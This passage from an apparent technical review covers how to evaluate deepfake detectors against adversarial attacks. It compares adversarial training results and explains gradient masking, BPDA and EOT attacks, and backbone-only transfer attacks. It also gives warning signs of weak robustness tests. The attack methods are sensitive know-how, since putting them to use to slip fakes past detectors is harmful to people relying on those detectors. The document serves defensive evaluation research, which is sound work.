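Khan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning*, give better evidence that face-swap detectors can avoid the collapse. They trained against five-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255, then tested with ten-step PGD. Their main detector, RealForensics, analyses short video clips and starts from a network pretrained on real talking faces.

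They compared plain PGD training and TRADES with their own method, AFSL, which minimises the sum of three terms:

L = L_class + 1 · [1 − cos(f(x), f(x_adv))] + 0.1 · cos(f(x_real), f(x_fake))

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The other two use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. One trains the network to give a clip and its attacked version similar features, and the other trains it to give a real clip and its fake counterpart different ones.

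The table shows the average AUC when the detector is trained on three kinds of manipulation from FaceForensics++ and tested on the fourth. StatAttack alters fakes to make their statistics resemble those of real images.

| Training | No attack | Ten-step PGD | StatAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.915 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| PGD training | 0.784 | 0.735 | 0.636 |
| TRADES | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.672 |
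| AFSL | 0.898 | 0.807 | 0.739 |

Even plain PGD training raised AUC under attack from almost zero to 0.735, though it lowered AUC on clean clips by 0.131. AFSL reduced that drop to 0.017 and was also more robust. The perturbation budget was 8/255, the same as in the experiments where detectors of synthetic images collapsed, so adversarial training at this budget does not fail on every kind of deepfake detector.

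The difference may come from the kind of evidence available to the detector. A face swap can disturb the shape or movement of a face over several frames, and small pixel changes may not hide that as easily as they hide a generator's faint traces. RealForensics had also learned useful features in pretraining, which could have kept it from learning to give every input the same answer. Khan and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

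Their attacks may also have been too weak. The detector with plain PGD training had an AUC of 0.784 without an attack, but 0.795 under an established white-box attack and 0.805 under a black-box one. An effective attack would have lowered the AUC. StatAttack reduced the performance of all three retrained detectors more than PGD did, so the PGD figures overstate their robustness to a determined attacker.

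Under PGD, AFSL kept an AUC of 0.836 on DeeperForensics and 0.817 on FaceShifter, much higher than on Celeb-DF. Both datasets apply new face-swapping methods to the same real videos as FaceForensics++, so these results show that the protection extends to new manipulations but don't test it on new people, cameras or recording conditions.

### When the attacker retrains too

Abdullah and colleagues tested adversarial training against an attacker who adapts to it. They fine-tuned the three detectors that had best resisted their modified face generator on a balanced set of 5,000 images, with fakes made using the CLIP-ResNet surrogate. They then retrained the attacker's surrogate on the same fakes and used it to make 1,000 new ones.

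| Detector | Recall degradation before retraining | After both sides retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Gram-Net | 47.20% | 3.43% |
| Patch-Forensics | 40.96% | 15.57% |
| UnivCLIP | 12.47% | 1.12% |

All three improved greatly, and not by calling everything fake. On a test set that included real photographs, the detectors and the surrogate had F1 scores between 94.6% and 99.4%. (F1 combines recall with the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct.)

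However, the figures before retraining are for images from the original surrogate, while those after are for images from the retrained one. Part of the improvement could therefore be because the new images are weaker attacks. But the newer detector D3, which had trained on neither set, was less accurate on the new images than on the original ones, which suggests that they aren't weaker.

The new attack also closely resembled the old one. The attacker used the same kind of surrogate, the same generator and the same fakes for retraining as the defender, but never had access to the new detectors' weights or outputs. Abdullah and colleagues therefore call adversarial training an immediate strategy and warn against treating it as a robust one. The detectors still lost some recall, and an attacker who produced a very different kind of fake might break them again.

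### Speech detectors

*SHIELD* (2025) reports that an early study on speech by Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022) found that adversarial training could make audio detectors more resilient, particularly when the method adapted during training. Later experiments show that the results depend heavily on what kind of change the training attack makes.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, trained a RawNet3 detector on 1.3 million real and synthetic recordings. They found it relied heavily on high frequencies, where attacks did the most damage. Their method, F-SAT, splits a recording into frequencies and attacks the strength of only those between 4 and 8 kHz, leaving their phase (the timing of the sound waves) unchanged. It then turns the result back into sound and trains the detector on both the original and attacked recordings.

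All three versions in the table use augmentation with ordinary audio distortions. The last two columns are for two-step attacks on the sound wave and on the strength of its frequencies.

| Training | Fakes caught, no attack | Sound-wave attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 94.7% | 66.1% | 57.3% |
| Plus adversarial training on the sound wave | 82.5% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
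| Plus F-SAT | 96.4% | 88.0% | 91.5% |

Adversarial training on the sound wave made the detector worse in every column of the results table, even against the type of attack it had trained on. Zhang, Hao and colleagues suggest that such attacks disrupt too many useful features at once for the detector to learn from them. F-SAT, another adversarial training method, improved the results in every column, but took eight days on one processor, compared with 4.5 days for training on the sound wave and two for ordinary training.

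The two-step test was weak because each step could change the recording by only 40% of the allowed maximum. An attack that started from the original recording could therefore reach at most 80% of that maximum. With five steps, F-SAT's accuracy under the sound-wave attack fell from 90.2% to 66.7% on real recordings and from 88.0% to 80.9% on fakes.

After F-SAT training, the detector's accuracy under a five-step attack on all frequencies up to 8 kHz was 63.8% on real recordings and 69.4% on fakes. Accuracy stayed above 93% on both when the attack was limited to 4 to 8 kHz, the band used in F-SAT training, so the training protected mainly against attacks in that band. Attacks with more steps might lower these figures further.

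Alavi (2026) ran much stronger tests in *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, with 1,500 attack steps against each retrained detector. The attack finds one short audio filter, which works like a fixed tone-control setting, and applies it to every fake. The filter's strength has no set limit.

To defend against it, Alavi trained a detector with a bank of eight filters, updating the filters throughout training to fool the current version of the detector. The updates reuse gradients that training computes anyway, as in "free" adversarial training. Each pass through the data took 6.9 minutes, compared with 6.7 for random filters and 4.4 for ordinary training.

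The results are equal error rates, meaning the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it raises false alarms. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%. The training data comes from ASVspoof 2019, while In-the-Wild contains real-world recordings from elsewhere. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Training | ASVspoof, clean | ASVspoof, attacked | In-the-Wild, clean | In-the-Wild, attacked |
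|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 37.2% |
| Random filters | 1.6% | 8.7% | 13.2% | 36.7% |
| Worst-case filters | 1.5% | 5.1% | 13.1% | 27.8% |
| One-step adversarial noise | 1.4% | 6.4% | 11.5% | 44.9% |

Worst-case filters gave some protection on real-world recordings, but random filters, a form of augmentation, gave almost none. Alavi preregistered this comparison after an earlier preregistered one had failed to favour worst-case filters. Over ten training runs, the error rate under attack was 28.7% with worst-case filters and 36.7% with random ones, a difference of 8.0 points (95% interval 4.8 to 10.6).

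The advantage over ordinary training is less certain, because it appeared in four of five runs and the comparison was not part of the registered plan. The attack was also not at full strength. Tripling its length raised the average error rate of two detectors with worst-case filters from 32.3% to 36.1%.

Training with adversarial noise, the usual form of adversarial training for speech detectors, helped on familiar recordings but made the detector perform worse on real-world recordings than ordinary training did. A developer who tested only on ASVspoof would have concluded that it worked. Alavi tried only one untuned version, so better settings might avoid the harm.

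When to stop training mattered at least as much as the attacks. Developers usually keep the version with the lowest error on fakes from familiar speech generators. In a further experiment on validation data, Alavi instead chose versions by how well they performed on fakes from generators absent from training, both with and without a short attack. For the ordinary detector, this meant choosing a much earlier version, which cut the error rate under attack from 47.4% to 18.3% on fakes from a third group of generators.

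Under the same rule, the detector with worst-case filters reached 19.5% under attack and made about twice as many errors on clean recordings (10.5% compared with 5.1%). These results come from three training runs on a single dataset, and Alavi had not yet repeated them on the main test sets. If they hold up, stopping an ordinary detector's training sooner may provide much of the apparent benefit of adversarial training on speech detectors.

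## How must a defence be tested before it is believed?

A defence is credible only if people who know exactly how it works have tried hard to break it and failed. When researchers tested published defences for general image classifiers this way, most were far weaker than their developers had reported.

### What makes an attack adaptive

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For example, a threat model might give the attacker the detector's weights and allow changes of up to 8/255 to each colour value. If the developer later changes the defence, the attacker may adapt again, so earlier results no longer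 count.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) takes from cryptography the rule that security must not depend on hiding the method. A defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from the system's answers. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image qualify, but a fixed random number added to every score does not, because an attacker can find it by comparing the scores with the expected ones.

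Papers on robustness often run together three tests of very different strength:

- Replaying old images. The evaluator attacks an undefended model and shows the resulting images to the defended one. The 1.1% attack success rate that Serrano and colleagues reported for face-swap detectors came from this kind of test.
- Running a standard attack on the new model. PGD or AutoAttack, with the usual settings, looks for the defended model's own weak points. It can find them only if the model's gradients point somewhere useful.
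- Running an adaptive attack. The evaluator builds the defence into what the attack tries to achieve.

For a defence that processes the image with a step g before the classifier f, the adaptive attack looks for

max over permitted δ of L(f(g(x + δ)), y)

An attack on f alone may produce changes that g happens to remove, which shows nothing about changes chosen to survive g.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

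A gradient attack can fail even when harmful changes exist within the budget, because the gradient doesn't lead to them. Researchers call this gradient masking. It is easy to cause, as the linear detector from the earlier example shows. That detector gives a fake a score of 2.94, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 lowers the score to −1.78.

Suppose the developer now rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before computing the score. A very small change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero. PGD uses the gradient to choose how to change the image, so the attack fails and the detector looks perfectly robust.

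But the attacker can ignore the rounding when choosing a direction and shift every value by eight steps, as before. If the values are evenly spread, about half of them cross a rounding boundary and jump by 16, while the others don't move. The average change is still eight, so the score still falls by about 4.72 and the fake passes as real.

Athalye and colleagues call the general version of this trick backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The evaluator runs the input through the real defence, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the step that has no useful gradient. For rounding, the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged.

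Randomness hides gradients in another way. If the defence adds noise or resizes the image at random, each run gives a different gradient, and any single one may mislead. Evaluators therefore average over k random versions t₁, …, tₖ of the processing step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

gradient ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

One defence resized and padded images at random. Its developers considered it computationally impossible to attack many of the random choices at once, and their own strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues built an attack that averaged over the random choices, and it reduced accuracy to zero.

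Multiplying every weight in the linear detector by 100 causes saturation. The fake's score becomes 294, and the attack now lowers it by 472, so the verdict still changes. However, the gradient of the loss shrinks by a factor of about e^(−294), or 10^(−128), which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. An evaluator can avoid the problem by attacking the raw score instead of the loss.

Some defences run the image through a long series of steps, and an attack used to test them has to account for every step. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that cleans an image's CLIP features in ten optimisation steps. The paper reported 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, compared with an earlier best of 71.7%. But its evaluation code treated part of each cleaning step as a constant, so the attack couldn't account for how the cleaning would respond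 to a changed image.

In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) restored the missing part of the gradient, and the two versions of CLIPure fell from 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0%. Zhang, Bi and colleagues have since added a correction to their paper, in which they attribute the original result to the same error.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) identifies memory use and unstable random gradients as the main obstacles to testing such defences properly. An evaluator without enough memory to follow the gradient through the full computation may cut it short, which makes the defence look better than it is.

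### The record on image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were said to be robust to white-box attacks but had no formal guarantee. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The other two withstood the attacks, and both used forms of adversarial training.

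One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value into a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to give 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% from adversarial training alone. The hidden gradients had weakened the attacks used in training, so the network had learned to resist only weak attacks.

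Adaptive testing then became normal practice, but the results hardly improved. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, nearly all of which had been published with an adaptive evaluation. They circumvented all thirteen and reduced the accuracy of most to that of an undefended model under attack.

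The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Developers had often tested their defences with an attack designed for an earlier one. Others had chosen a loss that didn't track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search for the highest loss could end at an image the model still classified correctly.

We can't estimate from these samples what share of all defences would fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to cover different strategies, and failed attempts to break a defence are less likely to be published. But all thirteen had passed peer review, so neither peer review nor the developers' own adaptive test is strong evidence that a defence works. By 2025, more than thirty published defences had failed under later analysis (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, *AutoAdvExBench*, 2025). *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*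 (2026) reports that defences are still being published and then broken. It adds that adversarial training does hold up, but scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

Some defences hold up under a proper test. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress an image and rebuild it before classification. One, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its true gradients but failed against attacks that used approximate ones. Two others, which rebuild more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks.

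Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate the testing of defences, because each defence needed its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of real defences, and the best agent broke 21% of them. A later version of the paper reports 37% for several agents combined, and 87% for simplified defences written as exercises. The first version used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current ones, so the share is probably higher now, and developers may soon have little excuse for not testing their defences against attack.

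### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. The network receives several copies of an image at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Separate classifiers then make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because these predictions are often still correct when an attack fools the final layer.

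A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions from a network's layers. It rescales their scores, then takes a high-ranking score for each class, such as the third highest, instead of the average, so one badly fooled layer can't decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, similar to or better than the best adversarially trained models.

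They also argued that the gradients were sound, because attacks on their model produced changes that people could recognise, such as cat-like features when the target class was "cat". Adversarially trained models often have this property too.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the original evaluation. They retrained the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. It found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the claim. They then trained the defence with the published code and built a stronger attack in stages:

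| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Plus: attack a copy that uses a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Plus: average over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Plus: more steps, more averaging, a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

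Removing CrossMax while building the attack made the largest single difference on CIFAR-10. The finished images still fooled the model with CrossMax in place, so much of its apparent protection came from hiding gradients from the attack. The test used only 100 images, so the final figures could be several points off, but that can't explain a fall of 51 points. The published code also builds a smaller model than the one that produced the 72% figure.

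The first version of the re-evaluation reported near-zero accuracy, but its attack had a serious error. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack exceeded the perturbation budget because each of up to 20 rounds started from the previous round's output and could add another 8/255, for a possible total of 160/255. The table above comes from the corrected version, which recommends saving the attacked images and checking them against the original defence with a separate program.

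Fort measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the model. That is compatible with 13.6% for the smaller version, and it is also only an upper limit. He also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count, because a lecture audience misread two of the attacked images just as the model had. Two images are little evidence, and the argument doesn't apply to deepfake detectors, because how people describe an image doesn't change whether it is fake.

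### Warning signs a reader can check

Readers can spot several signs of a weak test in a paper's own results. The accuracies below are invented examples for four detectors tested on equal numbers of real and fake images.

| Test | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92% | 84% | 93% | 91% |
| White-box PGD, 8/255 | 48% | 88% | 71% | 55% |
| Black-box attack, 8/255 | 63% | 89% | 39% | 68% |
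| White-box PGD, unlimited budget | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34% |

Detector A's results are consistent with one another. Detector B is more accurate under attack than without it, which can't happen with a competent attack, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The face-swap detector that Khan and colleagues trained with PGD had a milder form of this problem.

Detector C is 71% accurate against an attacker who has its weights, but only 39% accurate against one who doesn't. An attacker with the weights can also use any attack that doesn't need them, so the detector's robust accuracy is at most 39%, not 71%. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack. For Detector C, that share is between 10% and 39%, depending on how many images fool it under both attacks.

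Detector D still gets 34% right when the attacker may change the image without limit. Such an attacker could replace a fake with a real photograph, or the reverse, so accuracy should be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a real case, in which a network kept 16% accuracy against an attack with a budget of 255/255. (The exception is a detector that gives every image the same answer, but its clean accuracy gives it away.)

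A budget of 128/255 is enough for a useful check because it lets an attacker turn every image the same shade of grey, and no detector can then exceed 50% accuracy on a balanced set.

Accuracy that rises with the perturbation budget is another bad sign. CLIPure seemed more robust at 4/255 than at 2/255 on a set of car photographs, and Zhang, Bi and colleagues at first attributed this to randomness. A result is also suspect if FGSM does more damage than PGD, or if random noise causes errors that a gradient attack misses.

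A defence can seem robust only because the attack stopped too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) checked for this by extending the main attack to 180 steps and adding a fresh start with another attack. One defence lost a further 2.5 points of accuracy and another lost 15, so the shorter attack had clearly overstated the second defence's robustness.

Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a defence works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise treating five signs of hidden gradients as a sufficient test, because some defences hide their gradients without showing these signs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give a similar warning about their own, longer checklist.

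### What if the attacker can't see the detector?

Many people who post deepfakes will never have the detector's weights. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) treats attackers who see only a system's decisions as the most representative threat to real systems. A survey cited in *Ares* (2022) found that most of the organisations questioned knew about adversarial examples but described the subject as "futuristic".

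Carlini, Athalye and colleagues accept that a defence's purpose should determine how it is tested. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but a developer who claims only black-box robustness needn't prove white-box robustness. In the corrected evaluation of CLIPure, one version kept 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a black-box query attack but 0.1% under a white-box attack with approximated gradients. The black-box figure is useful only to an operator who can keep the model secret.

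A black-box attacker may still know how the defence works. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) presents a defence that distorts the scores a model returns, to mislead anyone who adjusts an image by trial and error. With the first version of the defence, the model was 81.4% accurate under ordinary query attacks, but 57.3% accurate against an attacker who knew about the distortion and searched in the opposite direction. With a revised version, the model was 76.4% accurate under the same adaptive attack.

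Those adaptive tests allowed only 100 queries, while NIST says attacks usually need up to 1,000. Distorting the scores also doesn't help against a transfer attack, which doesn't use them. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) likewise claims protection only against query attacks. It tests that limited claim reasonably, using two adaptive query attacks and reporting the more successful one as its main result.

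A black-box test of a deepfake detector should also include transfer attacks from surrogate models as close to the target as the attacker could plausibly get. Many detectors rely on a public backbone such as CLIP, so an attacker may already have all of the detector except its small final classifier.

Replaying old attacked images supports an even narrower claim, that the detector can handle files made to fool other detectors. This has some practical value because such files may already be in circulation. A standard attack on the new model gives an upper limit on its robustness. Both tests can also rule out a defence with little computation, because a defence that fails against an attacker who doesn't know about it will also fail against one who does.

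## Can better features make a detector robust?

Better features make a detector much harder to fool with attacks built on a different kind of network. They protect it far less against attackers who know which features it uses, and few developers have tested that case thoroughly.

Using better features is appealing because it needs no attacked images in training. The linear detector in the earlier example failed because it added up thousands of faint clues, each of which an attacker could cancel. A detector that relied on evidence an attacker can't easily remove would avoid this problem. Researchers have looked for such evidence in the statistics of an image's frequencies, in the features of large backbones, and in how well a generative model can reproduce the image.

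### Statistics that an attacker might overlook

Shahjahan and colleagues modified six existing detectors and trained them without any attacked images. They built the full version of their defence only into D3, where it works as follows:

1. The detector cuts the image into patches, shuffles them and rotates them at random by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This breaks up the scene but leaves the fine texture within each patch. The original D3 already shuffled patches, and adding the rotation brought no gain in a separate test.
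2. A denoising network called MM-BSN estimates the image's noise residual, and a small network condenses it into 1,024 numbers.
3. A frozen CLIP backbone turns the original image and the shuffled one into 1,024 features each.
4. An attention module learns how the three sets of numbers relate to one another. In parallel, a second module applies a discrete cosine transform to them and computes the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the results.
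5. A linear classifier turns the output of both modules into a score.

The other five detectors use a simpler version. The modified DCT detector computes the frequency coefficients of each patch and keeps only the four statistics for low, middle and high frequencies. The remaining four detectors combine similar statistics with other image features.

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from rare, extreme values. For coefficients X with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

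kurtosis = average of ((X − μ)/σ)⁴

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis raises each deviation to the fourth power, so a coefficient five standard deviations from the mean counts 625 times as much as one that is one standard deviation away.

### Why kurtosis might survive a content edit

Shahjahan and colleagues note that the content-editing attack changes the weights of its generator, StyleGAN2, but keeps the upsampling layers that cause the peaks in the frequency spectrum described earlier. These peaks are a few very large coefficients. The researchers also argue that the attacker's surrogates respond mainly to content and to the strength of low and middle frequencies. Correcting the mean and variance of the coefficients would then help fool the surrogates, but removing rare outliers would not.

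They model this with a mixture. Most coefficients follow a normal distribution with variance 1, while a small share p follows one with a much larger variance τ². The mixture has

variance = 1 − p + pτ²

kurtosis = 3(1 − p + pτ⁴) / (1 − p + pτ²)²

If 1% of the coefficients have five times the usual spread, the variance rises by only 24%, but the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 14.

Their measurements seem to fit. The high-frequency coefficients had an average kurtosis of 3.17 in 741 real images and 22.4 in 925 fakes. But the averages cover only images that the modified Resynthesis detector classified correctly, so they leave out the fakes that fooled it.

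The average of 925 is also puzzling, because the modified detector can't have caught more than 838 fakes in any of the three main attacked sets. Each set contains 1,000 fakes, and the detector lost at least 16% of its recall on each. The average may therefore include fakes that nobody had attacked.

Abdullah and colleagues' earlier finding also casts doubt on the premise, because they saw no clear artefacts in the average spectrum of their attacked faces. Outliers could remain in single images but disappear from the average if their positions varied between images. But upsampling artefacts tend to appear at the same frequencies in every image, so the two findings are hard to reconcile.

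### Results on five weaker detectors

The table shows recall degradation before and after the modification, for attacks guided by each of the three surrogates. Shahjahan and colleagues measured the "before" figures for DE-FAKE and Patch-Forensics themselves because they could not reproduce the original ones.

| Detector | EfficientNet | ViT | CLIP-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | 57.43% → 27.81% | 53.41% → 16.76% | 88.35% → 9.80% |
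| DE-FAKE | 26.90% → 3.63% | 28.57% → 8.48% | 40.49% → 11.63% |
| CNN-F | 40.06% → 15.44% | 32.23% → 10.50% | 70.85% → 15.03% |
| Resynthesis | 44.58% → 23.21% | 37.39% → 16.22% | 73.96% → 24.93% |
| Patch-Forensics | 43.43% → 30.89% | 34.05% → 23.30% | 72.76% → 58.60% |

DCT, the weakest detector in the original study, improved the most. Patch-Forensics improved the least, and all three of its new results are worse than those Abdullah and colleagues published for the unmodified version. Its modification also replaced a small network that processes tiny patches with a ResNet-50 that processes much larger ones, so the new statistics may not explain even its modest gain.

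Shahjahan and colleagues trained these five detectors on the same unattacked faces that Abdullah and colleagues had used, so unfamiliar images don't explain the difference. The detectors may instead have become more likely to call any image fake, which would reduce the recall they lose under attack even if their features were no better. The results for these five detectors can't rule this out, because they include neither starting recall nor the error rate on real images.

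The test set of ordinary faces contains 1,000 real images. If the 741 correctly classified real images came from that set, the modified Resynthesis detector labelled about 26% of the real images as fake. The original version's precision and recall on the same set imply that it mislabelled only about 1% of them.

### What explains the improvement in D3?

D3's headline accuracy rose from 81.9% to 97.15%, but that test set probably contains ordinary StyleGAN2 faces rather than attacked ones, as explained earlier. On the attacked faces, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 91.2% for the CLIP-ResNet surrogate, from 81.3% to 92.9% for ViT and from 85.9% to 94.8% for EfficientNet.

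But the two versions of D3 had different training data. The original used its published weights. Shahjahan and colleagues trained the modified version on 36,000 images, drawn equally from the eight generators in GenImage and the ordinary StyleCLIP faces, so about 4,000 were StyleCLIP faces. Training on these would probably help the detector recognize attacked StyleCLIP faces too. Retraining the original D3 on the same images would have shown how much the training data helped.

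The results fit this explanation. If the headline set is indeed unattacked, the CLIP-ResNet attack lowered the modified detector's accuracy by about six points (97.15% to 91.2%) and the original's by about three (81.9% to 78.8%). The modified detector is still much more accurate under attack, but it had most of that advantage before the attack.

Shahjahan and colleagues added the statistics one at a time. D3 reached 85.3% with the mean alone, 79.0% after adding variance, 79.6% after adding skewness and 97.15% after adding kurtosis. They attribute the gain to kurtosis itself, since adding the other features did not help.

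However, they state that they ran no such comparisons after adding the noise-residual branch, and 97.15% is the accuracy of the complete detector. The last version therefore seems to have had the residual branch while the other three lacked it. Separating the two effects would have taken an estimated six to eight more weeks on an H100, a top-end graphics processor. Even without adversarial training, training the complete detector once took over two weeks, at about 14 hours for each pass through the data.

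The modified D3 performed well under ordinary handling, with an average precision of 0.9795 on the untouched headline set and between 0.947 and 0.983 after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot. On RAID's adversarial noise, the modification raised average precision only from 0.857 to 0.8725. RAID has four fakes for every real image, so guessing would score about 0.80 on the full set. If Shahjahan and colleagues used the full set, both versions of D3 ranked its images only a little better than chance.

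### The kurtosis of three numbers

The equations for the D3 version raise a further problem. After a step that shortens each set of features, the three branches supply 256 numbers each. For each of these 256 features, the statistics module computes four statistics across the branches. That makes 1,024 outputs, which is the length that Shahjahan and colleagues give. Each kurtosis therefore comes from only three values, and the kurtosis of three values is always 1.5 unless all three are equal.

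To see why, let a, b and c be the distances of the three values from their mean, so that a + b + c = 0, and let S = a² + b² + c². Squaring a + b + c shows that ab + bc + ca = −S/2. Squaring that gives a²b² + b²c² + c²a² = S²/4, because the remaining terms all contain the factor a + b + c. It follows that

a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = S² − 2(S²/4) = S²/2

kurtosis = (S²/6) / (S/3)² = 1.5

For the values 0, 1 and 5, for example, the distances are −2, −1 and 3. Their squares add up to 14 and their fourth powers to 98, which is half of 14².

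If the released code follows the published equations, kurtosis gives this detector no information about the image. The jump from 79.6% to 97.15% must then have another cause, such as the residual branch or some difference between the training runs. Either way, the argument about spikes in the spectrum would not apply directly to this version, because its transform runs across three sets of features, not the image's frequencies. The problem does not affect the other five detectors, because they calculate kurtosis from many image coefficients.

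### An attack aimed at kurtosis

If a statistic reacts strongly to a few outliers, an attacker can shift it by changing a few coefficients. In the mixture example, bringing 1% of the coefficients back to their normal spread would lower the kurtosis from 14 to 3.

Shahjahan and colleagues made a first attempt at such an attack by adding an objective to the content-editing attack, so that it also matched the kurtosis of real images in each frequency band. This cut the improved DCT detector's recall by about 30%. Attacks that ignored the defence had cut it by 9.80% to 27.81%, depending on the surrogate. Shahjahan and colleagues don't state which surrogate they used for the new attack, so knowledge of the defence may have tripled the drop in recall or hardly changed it.

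Even 30% is far better than the original detector's 88.35%. But the attack targeted only one of the four statistics, and there is no sign that it used the detector's weights. A full adaptive attack should be possible without special techniques, because the frequency transform and the four statistics all have usable gradients. Shahjahan and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and say the result needs more testing.

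### Larger backbones

In the original study by Abdullah and colleagues, frequency features were the weakest under attack and CLIP's image features were the strongest. They also tested noise residuals, but for generalisation to new generators, without an attacker. Adding the residual's frequencies to DCT reduced its average recall degradation from 19.68% to 14.29% on eight fully fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, but only from 19.69% to 19.21% on eight versions made with a lighter fine-tuning method.

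UnivConv2B was built to test whether a detector with a stronger backbone would resist attacks better. It works like UnivCLIP but uses OpenCLIP-ConvNext-Large, a backbone trained on two billion image-caption pairs, five times as many as UnivCLIP's backbone. UnivConv2B caught 97.6% of fakes without an attack. Its recall degradation was 0.10% with the EfficientNet and CLIP-ResNet surrogates and 0.41% with ViT, so it still caught at least 97% of attacked fakes.

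This is the best result of any detector in that study, and it needed neither adversarial training nor new statistics. It may be due to UnivConv2B's backbone differing in architecture and training data from all three surrogates, rather than to the extra training data. Those differences would make attacks transfer less well whatever the backbone's size. UnivCLIP was harmed most by the CLIP-ResNet surrogate, and both use OpenAI backbones trained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

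Abdullah and colleagues recognised that an attacker might also use a better backbone. They wanted to build a surrogate on UnivConv2B's backbone, but it needed a different software version from the one StyleCLIP used. The 0.41% figure therefore comes from attackers whose surrogates were all trained on much less data than the target.

In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues measured how much an attack's success depends on the match between surrogate and target. They ran PGD at 8/255 against two CLIP-based detectors, UnivCLIP and DRCT-CLIP, and two convolutional networks, DRCT-ConvB and Corvi. The table gives the AUC of the CLIP-based detectors on images made against each of the others.

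| Target | No attack | Surrogate: the other CLIP detector | Surrogate: DRCT-ConvB | Surrogate: Corvi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivCLIP | 0.914 | 0.180 | 0.805 | 0.775 |
| DRCT-CLIP | 0.877 | 0.075 | 0.623 | 0.636 |

Attacks made with a surrogate that had the same type of backbone as the detector made each detector perform much worse than guessing, while attacks made with a different kind of surrogate reduced performance moderately. UnivConv2B has not yet been tested against a surrogate with its own type of backbone.

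### What if the attacker knows the backbone?

*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who has the weights of a detector's public backbone but not the small classifier on top of it. The attacker trains a substitute classifier on real and fake images, then uses PGD to move an image's features towards the wrong class.

The table compares this attack with a full white-box attack, both at 8/255. The success rates include only images the detector classified correctly before the attack.

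| Backbone | AUC before attack | White-box success | Success knowing only the backbone | AUC after the backbone-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.88 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Swin | 0.79 | 100% | 99% | 0.00 |
| DINOv2 | 0.83 | 62% | 56% | 0.49 |

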